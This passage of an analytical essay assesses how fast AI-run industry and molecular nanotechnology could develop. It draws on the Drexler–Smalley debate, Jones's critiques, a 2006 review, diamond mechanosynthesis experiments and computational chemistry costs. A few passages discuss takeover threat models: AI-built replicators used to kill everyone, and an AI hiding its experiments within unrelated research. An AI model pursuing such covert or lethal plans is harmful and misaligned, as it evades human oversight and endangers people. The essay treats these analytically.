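| 1 | about 2 years | 64 times |
| 3 | about 6 years | about 260,000 times |
| 5 | about 10 years | about a billion times |

The energy available to run robots limits how many there can be. Davidson and Hadshar imagine using 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth to power robots that need 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. That would support about 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times more than the 100,000 or so humanoid robots that manufacturers had made by 2025. They calculate that by then the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling ones, and under a second on the most aggressive ones. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so extending the cost curves isn't enough to show where the acceleration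 would end.

The curves are uncertain guides even before that point. One reader objected that they record how quickly human engineers learned from experience, and that a superintelligence might learn far more from each batch. But Davidson and Hadshar mention that one essential kind of machine would hold back all the rest if it got cheaper only slowly and nothing could replace it.

### A speed limit taken from animals

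Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast robots could eventually replicate. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to stand in for machines that have to rebuild a whole economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, grow from egg to adult in seven days in warm conditions, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, doubling in a little over a day. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, double in about six weeks. From these cases, Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the limit on how fast robots could double.

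One reader objected that biology sets a minimum for engineers to beat rather than a limit, as Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, since a cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast a robot can run. But the comparison with biology may also make fast doubling look too easy. Fruit flies multiply that quickly only when they are sitting on food that other organisms have already made. A factory with the same advantage would receive finished parts from outside, whereas a self-sufficient industry has to start from ore and sunlight.

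Small size is the other reason to expect faster doubling at the end of the process, and Davidson and Hadshar use it to explain why nanotechnology would follow robot factories. Small machines can take in more material for their weight, and they take less time to build. In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, an engineer applied this to an ordinary machine shop. If every machine is five times smaller in each direction, most industrial processes run about five times faster, though some, such as heating things in ovens, don't. The machines and their products both weigh 125 times less, so the shop can make its own weight in machinery in a fifth of the time. With round-the-clock working and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, the engineer estimated a doubling time of about five weeks. The small shop could then build larger machines when needed.

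Shrinking a lathe by a factor of five is ordinary engineering, but shrinking it until it handles single molecules means inventing a different kind of machine. The scaling rule and the fruit fly don't help estimate how long that would take, and Davidson and Hadshar don't estimate it either. They put nanotechnology last because they expect larger machines to reach their limits, leaving a strong incentive to build smaller ones, but we can't predict from that incentive when anyone would succeed.

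Davidson returned to the subject with the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of the podcast *ForeCast* released on 22 January 2026. The episode's outline keeps the three stages but calls the later two "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". It also covers the case for weekly doubling times, the limits that natural resources impose, whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, and why the industrial explosion gets only about 1 percent of the attention that the explosion in AI ability does.

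### Asking how hard one technology is

The research group Epoch AI argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have neglected how hard the technologies themselves are to develop. Its example is a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that superhuman AI agents would probably develop something like molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but doubts the further assumption that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, and hardly anyone has worked out how hard molecular fabrication would be by comparison.

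Epoch AI regards growth rates in animals as weak evidence of how fast AI-run industry could grow. Fruit flies show that physical things can double in days, but nobody knows whether they are the right comparison. Measures such as GDP don't help much either, because a hundredfold increase wouldn't show whether the economy included fabricators.

Its proposal is a form of exploratory engineering that includes assumptions about AI. A researcher would choose one technology, define it precisely, and specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. The researcher would then estimate how long those workers would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use. The researcher could also change the assumptions, for example by making the workers a hundred times faster, and see how much sooner the technology would arrive.

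In response to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests considering the easier case of a billion AIs, each about as good as the best human experts. If they could develop molecular fabrication within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed, but their failure would at least show what extra ability it needed.

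Exploratory engineering has worked before. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI admits that it picked these successes in hindsight. The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation, which gave no indication of how long it would take. Neither did Feynman's estimate of data storage.

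### Binder's solar power system

Epoch AI could think of only one public example of such work, Binder's estimate of how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026) starts from the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to generate as much energy as its construction used. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than about a tenth a day, even if nothing else limits its growth.

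Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. Binder's design needs to last only one year, since by then newer panels would vastly outnumber the old ones. It is a plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average over day and night, so it would generate the energy used to make it in about 28 hours.

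With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system takes longer, about ten days, to generate the energy used to build it. More than half of that energy goes into wiring, converters and transmission lines. At that rate, the system could double about once a week. But robots also have to build the aluminium smelters and other plants that make the parts, and these use energy too. Including them raises the doubling time to 13 days, and delays in construction and processing raise it to 16. Binder tried four designs with various transport delays and found doubling times between about ten days and a month.

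This is a much firmer basis for expecting fast growth than fruit flies are, because every component has a stated weight and energy cost. But the design, which Binder worked out with the help of an AI model, still exists only on paper. Its cheap batteries depend on a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. The light-absorbing layers need iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Binder thinks seawater could supply more iodine, though, and other designs could do without caesium.

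Energy is also only one part of an economy. When Binder made energy free in his model of current industry, the shortest possible doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel limited growth. He estimates that the whole economy could double in four to eight months if it used known production methods from various decades and dropped things, such as offices, that exist only for human workers. Robots, vehicles and chips have long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics than a solar panel. The two-week doubling time for the power supply is therefore an upper limit on how fast everything else could grow.

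Binder estimates how fast a finished system could multiply, assuming decades of engineering progress. He doesn't estimate how long AI workers would take to develop it, though development is the step that matters most for molecular fabrication. He discusses atomically precise manufacturing only at the end, where he suggests that it might bring doubling times for energy down to several days if it could do everything locally and avoid long power lines. Nobody has yet published the kind of estimate Epoch AI wants for the time needed to develop a first fabricator.

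### Does molecular fabrication have to come last?

Drexler, who has thought about the development path for decades, now gives molecular fabrication a smaller place in his account of the future than he once did: "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." His article in AI Prospects welcomes the way AI has opened up protein design after forty years of disappointing progress. But he says a long chain of developments is still to come, starting with building whole systems out of proteins and continuing through several more generations of materials and devices. He presents the article as a heads-up that readers can largely set aside for now, because advances in robotics, production capacity and automated research would have broadly similar effects.

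Drexler's view fits the staged account well, since ordinary robots can change the world a great deal while the chain is still incomplete. But he doesn't estimate how many years completing the chain would take. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement that the problem is mostly one of thinking. How quickly a superintelligence could get through the several generations might depend on whether each needed only a few experiments or a new kind of laboratory.

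Several readers of *The Industrial Explosion* pressed this point. One suggested that a superintelligence might find nanotechnology easier than building clumsy humanoid robots, and quicker to improve through trial and error. Another said that if the AI could make the first molecular machinery with one laboratory and a few days' work, most of the analysis of robots would be irrelevant. Both are right that the order of the stages depends on how hard the first fabricator is to build. If it takes ten years, robot factories would have time to multiply enormously first, but they would hardly have begun if it takes a few weeks.

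A third possibility is to use biology instead of both. One reader proposed engineering organisms that multiply as fast as fruit flies, then merge and change form, as caterpillars do, into large animals that could do useful work. These would need no worldwide supply chain, and they could build mines and ordinary factories much sooner than a small stock of robots could. The reader thought this would probably be easier than molecular fabrication, which is reasonable because cells already do most of the chemistry.

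Fast breeding would not by itself make the organisms useful. As Davidson and Hadshar note, nobody can write instructions for a fly's brain as they can for a computer chip. Somebody would also have to invent the merging and the change of form, then test them on living things that take days or weeks to grow. Binder adds that fast-growing algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or carry energy over long distances, so the organisms would have to build conventional machinery for those jobs. They might therefore save some years by replacing the first robots, but the factories they built would face the same limits on smelting, power and chips as any other industry.

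## The case that it would take long laboratory work or would not work at all

The staged account assumes that molecular fabrication will arrive, though last. Many chemists and physicists doubt even that. Some think general-purpose fabricators are impossible, others think they are possible but would work less well than the kind of machinery found in cells, and others think only that developing them will take long experiment. These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them. Richard Jones wrote in 2004 that Drexler's approach did not fundamentally contradict any physical law. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* noted that IEEE Spectrum nevertheless gave his June 2008 article a subtitle in which tiny medical robots break physical law.

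### Fingers, water and a short list

The best-known argument for impossibility came from Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into nanotechnology in 1991. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would appear.

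Smalley pictured a robot that picks up atoms one at a time. A reaction involves several atoms around the site as well as the one being added, and Smalley thought the robot would need a finger to control each of them. The fingers are made of atoms too, so they can't be much thinner than the atoms they hold, and too few fit around a single reaction. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom bonds to the finger holding it and may not come off in the right place.

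Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters between him and Smalley (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). Drexler wrote that no proposal had ever included such fingers. The machine would bring one reactive molecule up to another, and the atoms in each would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. On this view, stickiness holds the parts together. Enzymes and ribosomes also position molecules without gripping single atoms.

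Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water. An assembler that relied on them could not make anything that water destroys, and biology has never made a silicon crystal, steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler meant enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley asked what it was, since chemists had not found it in centuries of looking.

Drexler answered that a molecular factory would contain no enzymes. Its positioning machinery would do much of what a catalyst does by holding two molecules at the best angle while their natural vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second. It would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent. For well-chosen molecules, Drexler expected each step to be as reliable as the switching in a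 computer.

Smalley was not persuaded and wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the intended reaction requires all the atoms involved to move together along a particular path. He thought the reactions that mechanical positioning could control reliably would make up "a very, very short list". He also took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, but failing to supply one does not amount to such an admission.

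By the end, Smalley's case rested on the need for water and the length of that list. The claim about water is weak, since industry already grows diamond from hot gas without it. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote to the same magazine in June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse this part of the argument.

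The short list of reactions is a better objection, though a few reactions might be enough. Ribosomes make every protein in a cell with one kind of joining reaction. A fabricator made of carbon and hydrogen would need only enough reactions to build its own parts and some useful products. No experiment has yet shown that such a set of reactions exists.

Some experiments bear on the stickiness problem. In 2000, a team used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which passes a current between a sharp tip and a surface, to take a simple organic reaction through all its steps. In 2003, another team moved chosen silicon atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. Laboratories achieved single steps of mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026, which is stronger evidence that controlled reactions are possible. It is now hard to maintain that sticky fingers rule out such reactions in general, but a handful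 of successes is also what we would expect if Smalley was right that the list of workable reactions is short.

### Jones's case for soft machines

Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible but disputes what they should be made of. His article *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) describes how differently a very small machine would behave in water than a large one. The Reynolds number (density × speed × size ÷ viscosity) measures a moving object's inertia relative to the fluid's drag. It is about a million for a human swimmer and about one ten-thousandth for a machine 100 nanometres across moving a millimetre a second, so the machine would stop almost the instant its motor did. Water molecules would jostle it constantly, its parts would flex, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

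Living cells use these conditions. Random motion carries molecules to where the cell needs them, and surface forces in water fold proteins and hold larger structures together. Jones argued that evolution had tuned this machinery very well over billions of years, so engineers should use soft materials and copy its methods. He thought Drexler's rigid machines would have to work against random motion and surface forces, and he judged that route "the least likely to deliver results". He expected the quickest progress from reusing biological parts, and advances in protein design since then support him. He also thought it unrealistic to expect a synthetic life form better adapted than natural ones within twenty years, and nobody had made one when that period ended in 2024.

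Proponents usually reply that the rigid machines would operate in a sealed vacuum rather than in water, so no liquid would slow them down or jostle them, and that stiff parts bend very little. Freitas and Merkle add that designers have long known about sticking. Feynman suggested in 1959 that very small bearings should run dry, and in 1987 Drexler worked out which symmetries would let two parts slide past each other easily.

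Jones took this reply seriously. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (late 2005), he described problems that would remain even in a vacuum and suggested research on each.

One problem is that the machine parts might not keep their shape. Designers had used computers to check that each atom had the right number of bonds at roughly normal angles, but the surfaces of real materials often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters end up with a coat resembling graphite. In Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, defenders of the rigid approach answer that most tiny diamonds stay diamond if other atoms cap the loose bonds on the surface. A reply to *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of adamantane. This ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice, capped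 with hydrogen, can melt at 270°C and crystallise again unchanged. That answers the objection for small, compact shapes, but Jones was more worried about strained and irregular ones, such as gears.

A vacuum would not stop the parts from wobbling with heat either. Jones accepted Drexler's calculation that a stiff arm could keep its tip steady to within the width of an atom, but doubted that this was enough, because in a real machine the mountings would wobble too. The LessWrong reply points out that probe microscopes routinely position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. But these microscopes have large, heavy frames, so they don't show that a machine with a frame only nanometres across could do the same.

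Jones thought *Nanosystems* had greatly underestimated friction. Moving parts lose energy to random vibration whenever their bonds stretch too far to act like simple springs, and the resulting heat could damage the parts. Later simulations have not settled how large this loss would be. Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2012) noted that published estimates for carbon nanotube bearings differed by as much as eight orders of magnitude. *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines* (2017) simulated a joint that turns on single chemical bonds inside a diamondoid housing, and found a drag coefficient of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ kg m² s⁻¹. The power lost is this coefficient times the square of the rotation speed in radians per second, or about 8 × 10⁻²² watts at a million turns a second. Five million billion devices with a thousand such joints each would lose only about four thousandths of a watt.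 Friction might therefore be a minor problem in a joint of this design, though nobody has built one.

Getting raw materials into the vacuum looks harder. A factory has to take in feedstock while keeping out water and oxygen, which would react with the exposed tools. Biological pumps can sort molecules, but they are flexible and make mistakes. One reader suggested aiming for "six sigma" reliability, an industrial standard that allows 3.4 errors per million. A device that used a million feedstock molecules a second would then admit a wrong one about three times a second. Two such filters in a row would cut this to about one a day, and three to about one in 800 years, but only if their errors were independent. Defenders say that sealed housings would protect a medical robot's gears from the molecules in the body, but a sealed factory would still have to let feedstock in.

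Jones also questioned the electric motor that would drive these machines, since Drexler had published only an outline of it. He doubted the step from soft machines to hard ones because the two need incompatible environments and different design principles.

He said that, as a referee, he would recommend rejecting a $50 million proposal for such a programme, giving its backers $2 million for preliminary studies, and asking them to come back in two years. He also called a fifteen-year timeline "simply not credible", and he was right, since those fifteen years ended in 2020. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 achieved single reactions and did not test motors, filters or bearings, so most of his list still stands. He had not changed his mind in a later post, *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, which called it "a bit of an understatement" to say that uploading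 minds with Drexler's nanobots depends on unproven technology.

### The 2006 review

Drexler ended his side of the 2003 exchange by calling for an independent scientific review. Something close to one was already planned in a law that Congress passed that year. Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture things. In self-assembly, molecules join up on their own as they move around in a liquid. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to consider more complex molecular manufacturing as well. Its findings are in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the council's review *A Matter of Size*.

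The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices, which industry was already making. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that molecular fabrication systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and neither could the best route to them. It did not call molecular fabrication impossible, but many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in a laboratory. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to build it. The committee compared the theoretical work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which turned out well, and to studies of space elevators, which have yet to produce anything.

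The review was more encouraging on Smalley's question about water. It noted that some enzymes work at unusual temperatures and pressures, and that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. It cautiously projected that if the smallest features chip factories could make kept halving every five years, atomic-scale patterning would reach industry in about forty years, or around 2046. Even then, the factories would be patterning surfaces, not building three-dimensional machines.

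The committee thought the theoretical arguments were not yet enough for a research plan. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations that were linked to the models and could guide the long-term vision. It also wanted them to identify a few basic experiments on which the long-term goal depended and to attempt some immediately useful proofs of principle. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* fairly presented this as support for experimental work, but no focused federal effort had followed by the time of Open Philanthropy's inquiry.

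### Ten months with diamond

One experiment of the kind the committee wanted began in 2008, but for years few people outside the field knew its results. titotal, a computational physicist, learned them by emailing the experimenter, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, and published them on 29 September 2023 in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. The title comes from Yudkowsky's phrase for tiny solar-powered replicators that an AI might use to kill everyone.

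The Nanofactory Collaboration planned to carry out mechanosynthesis on diamond, then use it to assemble complex structures under program control, run many such processes in parallel, and finally build a factory. It expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. titotal found that all the publications the collaboration listed were theoretical or computational. Only one experimental team had ever joined, and its leader, Moriarty, was a sceptic who had written a detailed critique of the proposals in 2004.

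Theoretical work had itself found problems. titotal went through one paper about a molecular tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool holds the pair with two atoms of germanium or silicon. Calculations showed that the pair would readily bond to the diamond, but it would then be attached to both the diamond and the tool. Pulling the tool away could leave the pair on the diamond or tear it off again, and tearing it off took less energy. In simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five and the silicon one failed every time. Two tools would fuse if they touched, and a tool could also ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour. The designers later reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this surprising but did not feel expert enough to judge it.

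Moriarty's team never got far enough to test such a tool. They first needed to see individual atoms on diamond with an atomic force microscope, which measures the forces on a sharp tip as it passes over a surface. In ten months they got a few blurred images. When the end of a tip loses its shape on silicon, a voltage pulse or a push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces were also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon needs little more than heating to about 1,200°C and cooling. Moriarty said one other group had been the first to get atomic detail on diamond with this kind of microscope, and titotal concluded that it was apparently still the only one.

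After about a year, the team switched to silicon and did much better. They flipped a tiny mechanical switch on the surface with a tip but did not deposit any atoms. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing a single carbon pair on diamond. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled the company's initials in xenon atoms.

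titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, factories of Drexler's kind were at least sixty years away, if they were possible at all. Earlier forecasts had certainly been too optimistic. In 1995 Drexler's rough figure for the arrival of molecular fabrication was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed no later than 2010.

The sixty-year guess is hard to use, though, because the rate of progress at the time was close to zero. One team spent less than a year on diamond, and the whole collaboration had much less money than it wanted. Their experience is good evidence that the first step is difficult and that theorists can miss practical obstacles, but it is much weaker evidence about what a large, well-funded programme could achieve.

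### How much an AI could speed this up

titotal also estimated what AI could do over the following decade, assuming no runaway improvement in AI itself. Faster software would have let the old project study more materials, perhaps including silicon, which might have led to something an experimenter could use. Machine learning could help to sort images, sharpen tips and position atoms. People would still have to prepare samples and work out what had gone wrong with the last experiment.

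titotal was less certain about a superintelligence, but expected experiments to hold it up as well. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, whereas a good quantum-chemical simulation of a small system can take days or weeks and a laboratory has to wait for parts. If the AI relied on human laboratories, it would work at a human pace. If it wanted to do without people, it would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would need people too and would probably take more than a few years.

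An essay from spring 2023, *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, makes a narrower argument about scenarios in which an AI with only an internet connection designs a replicator that works the first time someone builds it. A new circuit board sometimes works the first time because engineers already know exactly how each chip behaves, but molecular machines have no such well-tested parts. The necessary physical laws are known, but simulating a whole machine from them would take far too much computing. The AI could start from living cells, but it would still have to get them to form a network that could run software and communicate with it. It would also struggle to hide its experiments inside unrelated research, because it would need data so specific to these machines.

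The essay concludes that people could choose to delay replicators by years and use the time to study and correct the AI. It also lists developments that would weaken the argument, including factories that can make new machines without retooling, robots that can do laboratory work, and more research on molecular machines.

Yudkowsky replied that this way of thinking had failed before. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding, which he considered the hardest step toward nanotechnology. Then AlphaFold 2, an AI program far short of superintelligence, learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins. His example is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI can do only what present methods allow. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. No comparable collection exists for mechanosynthesis,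 and somebody would have to do the experiments to make one.

Another reader replied to Yudkowsky that AlphaFold still makes mistakes, and that small errors would add up in a design that had to work the first time. If a machine depends on fifty new steps and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole machine has about a 0.5 percent chance. At 99.9 percent a step, the chance rises to 95 percent, and a third reader expected a superintelligence to make far fewer errors than people do. A superintelligence could also include backups, so that the design would survive some failures, and build experiments into the plan. With experiments, the plan would no longer be a single attempt, but it could still be quick.

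The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought titotal had asked the wrong question. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years, and he thought the failure of a small human project was weak evidence about that. He argued that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted aeroplanes without knowing how to build one. Kokotajlo put the chance of some very powerful molecular factory at about 50 percent, and of a diamondoid one at about 5 percent, but admitted that these were wild guesses. titotal still guessed that even a million superintelligences would not succeed.

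They disagreed less about chemistry than this suggests. Both gave odds of about 95 percent or more that some material would permit replicators more impressive than living things, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive. They disagreed much more about how much help an AI would have. Kokotajlo imagined a whole country obeying the AI's instructions and thought an automated laboratory might then take a year or two. titotal doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, or that so many people would keep the project secret.

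Yudkowsky joined this discussion in November 2023. He said he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" and now spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the old word made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. The change makes his claim easier to defend, since an AI could choose from far more materials. But it may also give up the supposed advantage of diamondoid parts, which one of titotal's readers identified as being stiff enough to work the same way every time. Softer machines would depend on chance encounters and constant repair, as cells do, and might not be much easier to design. That would bring the plan close to the soft machines that Jones recommended.

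A better designer might have avoided some of the delays in Moriarty's ten months. titotal thought that only a specialist could have foreseen the trouble with diamond. An AI that had read all the published work on surfaces would be such a specialist, and might have started with silicon. But if it had needed diamond, it would still have had to move each damaged tip to the metal and back.

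## How much molecular design can be done by computation alone

The more an AI can calculate in advance, the fewer experiments like Moriarty's it has to wait for. In principle it could calculate nearly everything, because the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave, governs almost all of chemistry. But the computation needed to solve that equation exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. A designer needs one that is fast enough to run and accurate enough for the question.

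### Shape, motion and reactions

The designer of a molecular machine must predict what shape each part will take, how it will move at its working temperature, and which bonds will form or break when parts meet.

Researchers usually model a molecule's shape and motion with a force field, a set of formulas that treats atoms roughly as balls and bonds as springs. In molecular dynamics, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. This method suits gears, bearings and arms, whose bonds should stay as they are. Most traditional force fields fix the bonds in advance, so they can't simulate chemical reactions.

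To model reactions, chemists mostly use density functional theory (DFT). It calculates a molecule's energy from how densely the electrons are spread around the nuclei, which is much simpler than following all the electrons together. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler effects that electrons have on each other. Chemists instead choose among hundreds of approximate functionals. The simpler ones miss the weak long-range attraction between molecules that aren't bonded to each other, which matters for parts that slide past each other, so chemists usually add a separate correction for it.

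When DFT is not accurate enough, chemists turn to CCSD(T), often called the gold standard of quantum chemistry. It first treats each electron as responding only to the average effect of the others, then corrects for the way electrons avoid each other in pairs and, approximately, in threes. Its errors are often below one kilocalorie per mole, or about 0.043 electronvolts (eV), a standard known as chemical accuracy. For comparison, breaking a typical carbon-carbon single bond takes about 3.6 eV.

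### What larger systems cost

Doubling the size of a system multiplies the computation by 2³ = 8 in ordinary DFT, which scales as the cube of the size, and by 2⁷ = 128 in CCSD(T), which scales as the seventh power. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for DFT at a few hundred atoms. *Machine-learning interatomic potentials achieving CCSD(T) accuracy for systems with extended covalent networks* (Ikeda, Forslund and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for CCSD(T) at a few dozen.

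| Method | Cost of doubling the size | Practical size | Growth in size from a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force field | 2 times | 100,000 atoms or more | a million times |
| DFT | 8 times | a few hundred atoms | 100 times |
| CCSD(T) | 128 times | a few dozen atoms | about 7 times |

The last column suggests that using more computers is unlikely to be enough for an AI to get exact answers. But better programming can make a large difference at a given size. Fajen, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)*, ran the correction for threes on a short fragment of DNA. An older program had needed 28,000 node-hours (one node-hour is one computer running for an hour), and the new one needed fewer than eight, on a computer with eight graphics chips. The machines were very different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests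 a reduction by a factor of about 3,500 with no change in the scaling law. Because the computation grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, the same reduction would allow for a molecule only about 3.2 times larger.

Their program took just under eight hours for 63 atoms. By the same law, the 2,596-atom manipulator arm would take about 180 million years on the same computer. Nobody would do the calculation that way, though, because electrons respond mainly to their near neighbours. Chemists have used this fact to develop local versions of CCSD(T) that simplify the distant interactions. Their running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the molecule, and they can handle a few hundred atoms. A designer can also apply a slow method to the few atoms that react and a faster one to everything around them.

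Scaling laws can also mislead because *n* may count different things in each. If one method's computing time grows as 2ⁿ with the number of amino acids, and another's grows as *n*⁴ with the number of electrons, then 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵ for a chain of 50 amino acids, which is less than the 10¹⁶ that *n*⁴ reaches for a structure with 10,000 electrons.

Worst-case difficulty may also be irrelevant in practice. Finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary chain is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every possible chain. AlphaFold 2 still predicted the shapes of most natural proteins well, because evolution had selected those chains to fold and the model had many measured examples to learn from. A designer has an even easier task, because they can reject any structure that is hard to calculate.

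### What longer processes cost

Simulating long periods also takes a lot of computation, because the fastest bonds vibrate about once every ten femtoseconds and a simulation has to advance in steps of about one femtosecond to follow them. Simulating a nanosecond therefore takes a million steps, and a millisecond takes a trillion.

*UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast AI model of atomic forces. A 2026 version can calculate the forces on 1,000 atoms 24 times a second on one graphics chip. At that speed, a nanosecond takes about 12 hours to simulate, a microsecond 1.3 years and a millisecond 1,300 years. Drexler's manipulators would perform a million operations a second, so simulating a single operation in full would take more than a year. Adding chips helps much less than one might hope, because each time step depends on the one before.

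Most of that microsecond is uneventful, however, and chemists can often estimate how fast a reaction goes without simulating the wait. A reaction usually has to pass through a transition state, the highest-energy arrangement of atoms along its easiest path. The energy needed to reach that state largely determines the reaction's speed, so chemists can often just find the transition state and calculate its energy. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested learned force models on 29 organic reactions. Three of the models succeeded in 86 to 97 percent of cases, and each successful search needed only three to five force evaluations on average.

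This works when the designer knows which reaction to look for. If nobody has thought of a reaction, a long simulation might be the only way to discover it on a computer.

### Force models that learn from calculations

Learned force models are the largest recent change in this field. Like ordinary force fields, they calculate forces from the positions of atoms, but they are trained on DFT calculations and can represent bonds forming and breaking. Levine and colleagues assembled more than 140 million such calculations, which took billions of hours of processor time. Researchers only need to run these calculations once, and a trained model can then give in under a second an answer that DFT would take hours to produce.

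Some of this data is close to what mechanosynthesis needs, including silicon and germanium compounds and structures caught in the middle of a reaction. Levine and colleagues made some of these mid-reaction structures by pushing chosen atoms together or apart with an increasing artificial force until a reaction occurred, which is similar to what a molecular tool does to its target.

UMA was trained on this collection and four others, about half a billion structures in all. In two tests on molecules, its small and medium versions had typical energy errors of 0.044 to 0.093 eV, above the 0.043 eV that Wood and colleagues consider good enough for practical use. These errors are measured relative to DFT, so they don't include any error in DFT itself.

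Models do worse when compared with experiment. *UniFFBench* (2025) tested several general-purpose models against laboratory measurements and found that their raw speeds differed by about a factor of four, but their practical efficiency differed by a factor of more than 53 after allowing for simulations that failed to finish. Designers would therefore have to check that a model stays stable on their structure before trusting a long run.

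Ikeda and colleagues found a way to exceed the accuracy of DFT. They used a crude, fast method as a baseline and trained a model only on the difference between that baseline and a local version of CCSD(T). The training molecules were fragments with at most 30 carbon atoms. The model then worked on a flat carbon-and-hydrogen framework that repeats indefinitely, which is far too large for CCSD(T). Its energy errors on the training and test molecules were below 0.0004 eV per atom.

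Diamondoid parts are also extended networks of strong bonds, so a similar method could probably predict their shapes and vibrations very well. Predicting reactions would need different training data, because these fragments were mostly stable molecules vibrating with heat, without any bonds breaking.

### How accurate the energies are

Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, say that reliable predictions about making and breaking strong bonds typically need errors below about 0.043 eV. They trained an AI functional called Skala to learn the missing part of DFT from about 400,000 energy differences produced by more accurate methods. Its weighted error on a standard set of chemical problems was 0.12 eV (2.8 kilocalories per mole), which is lower than that of the best functionals of a type that needs more computation, but nearly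 three times the 0.043 eV threshold.

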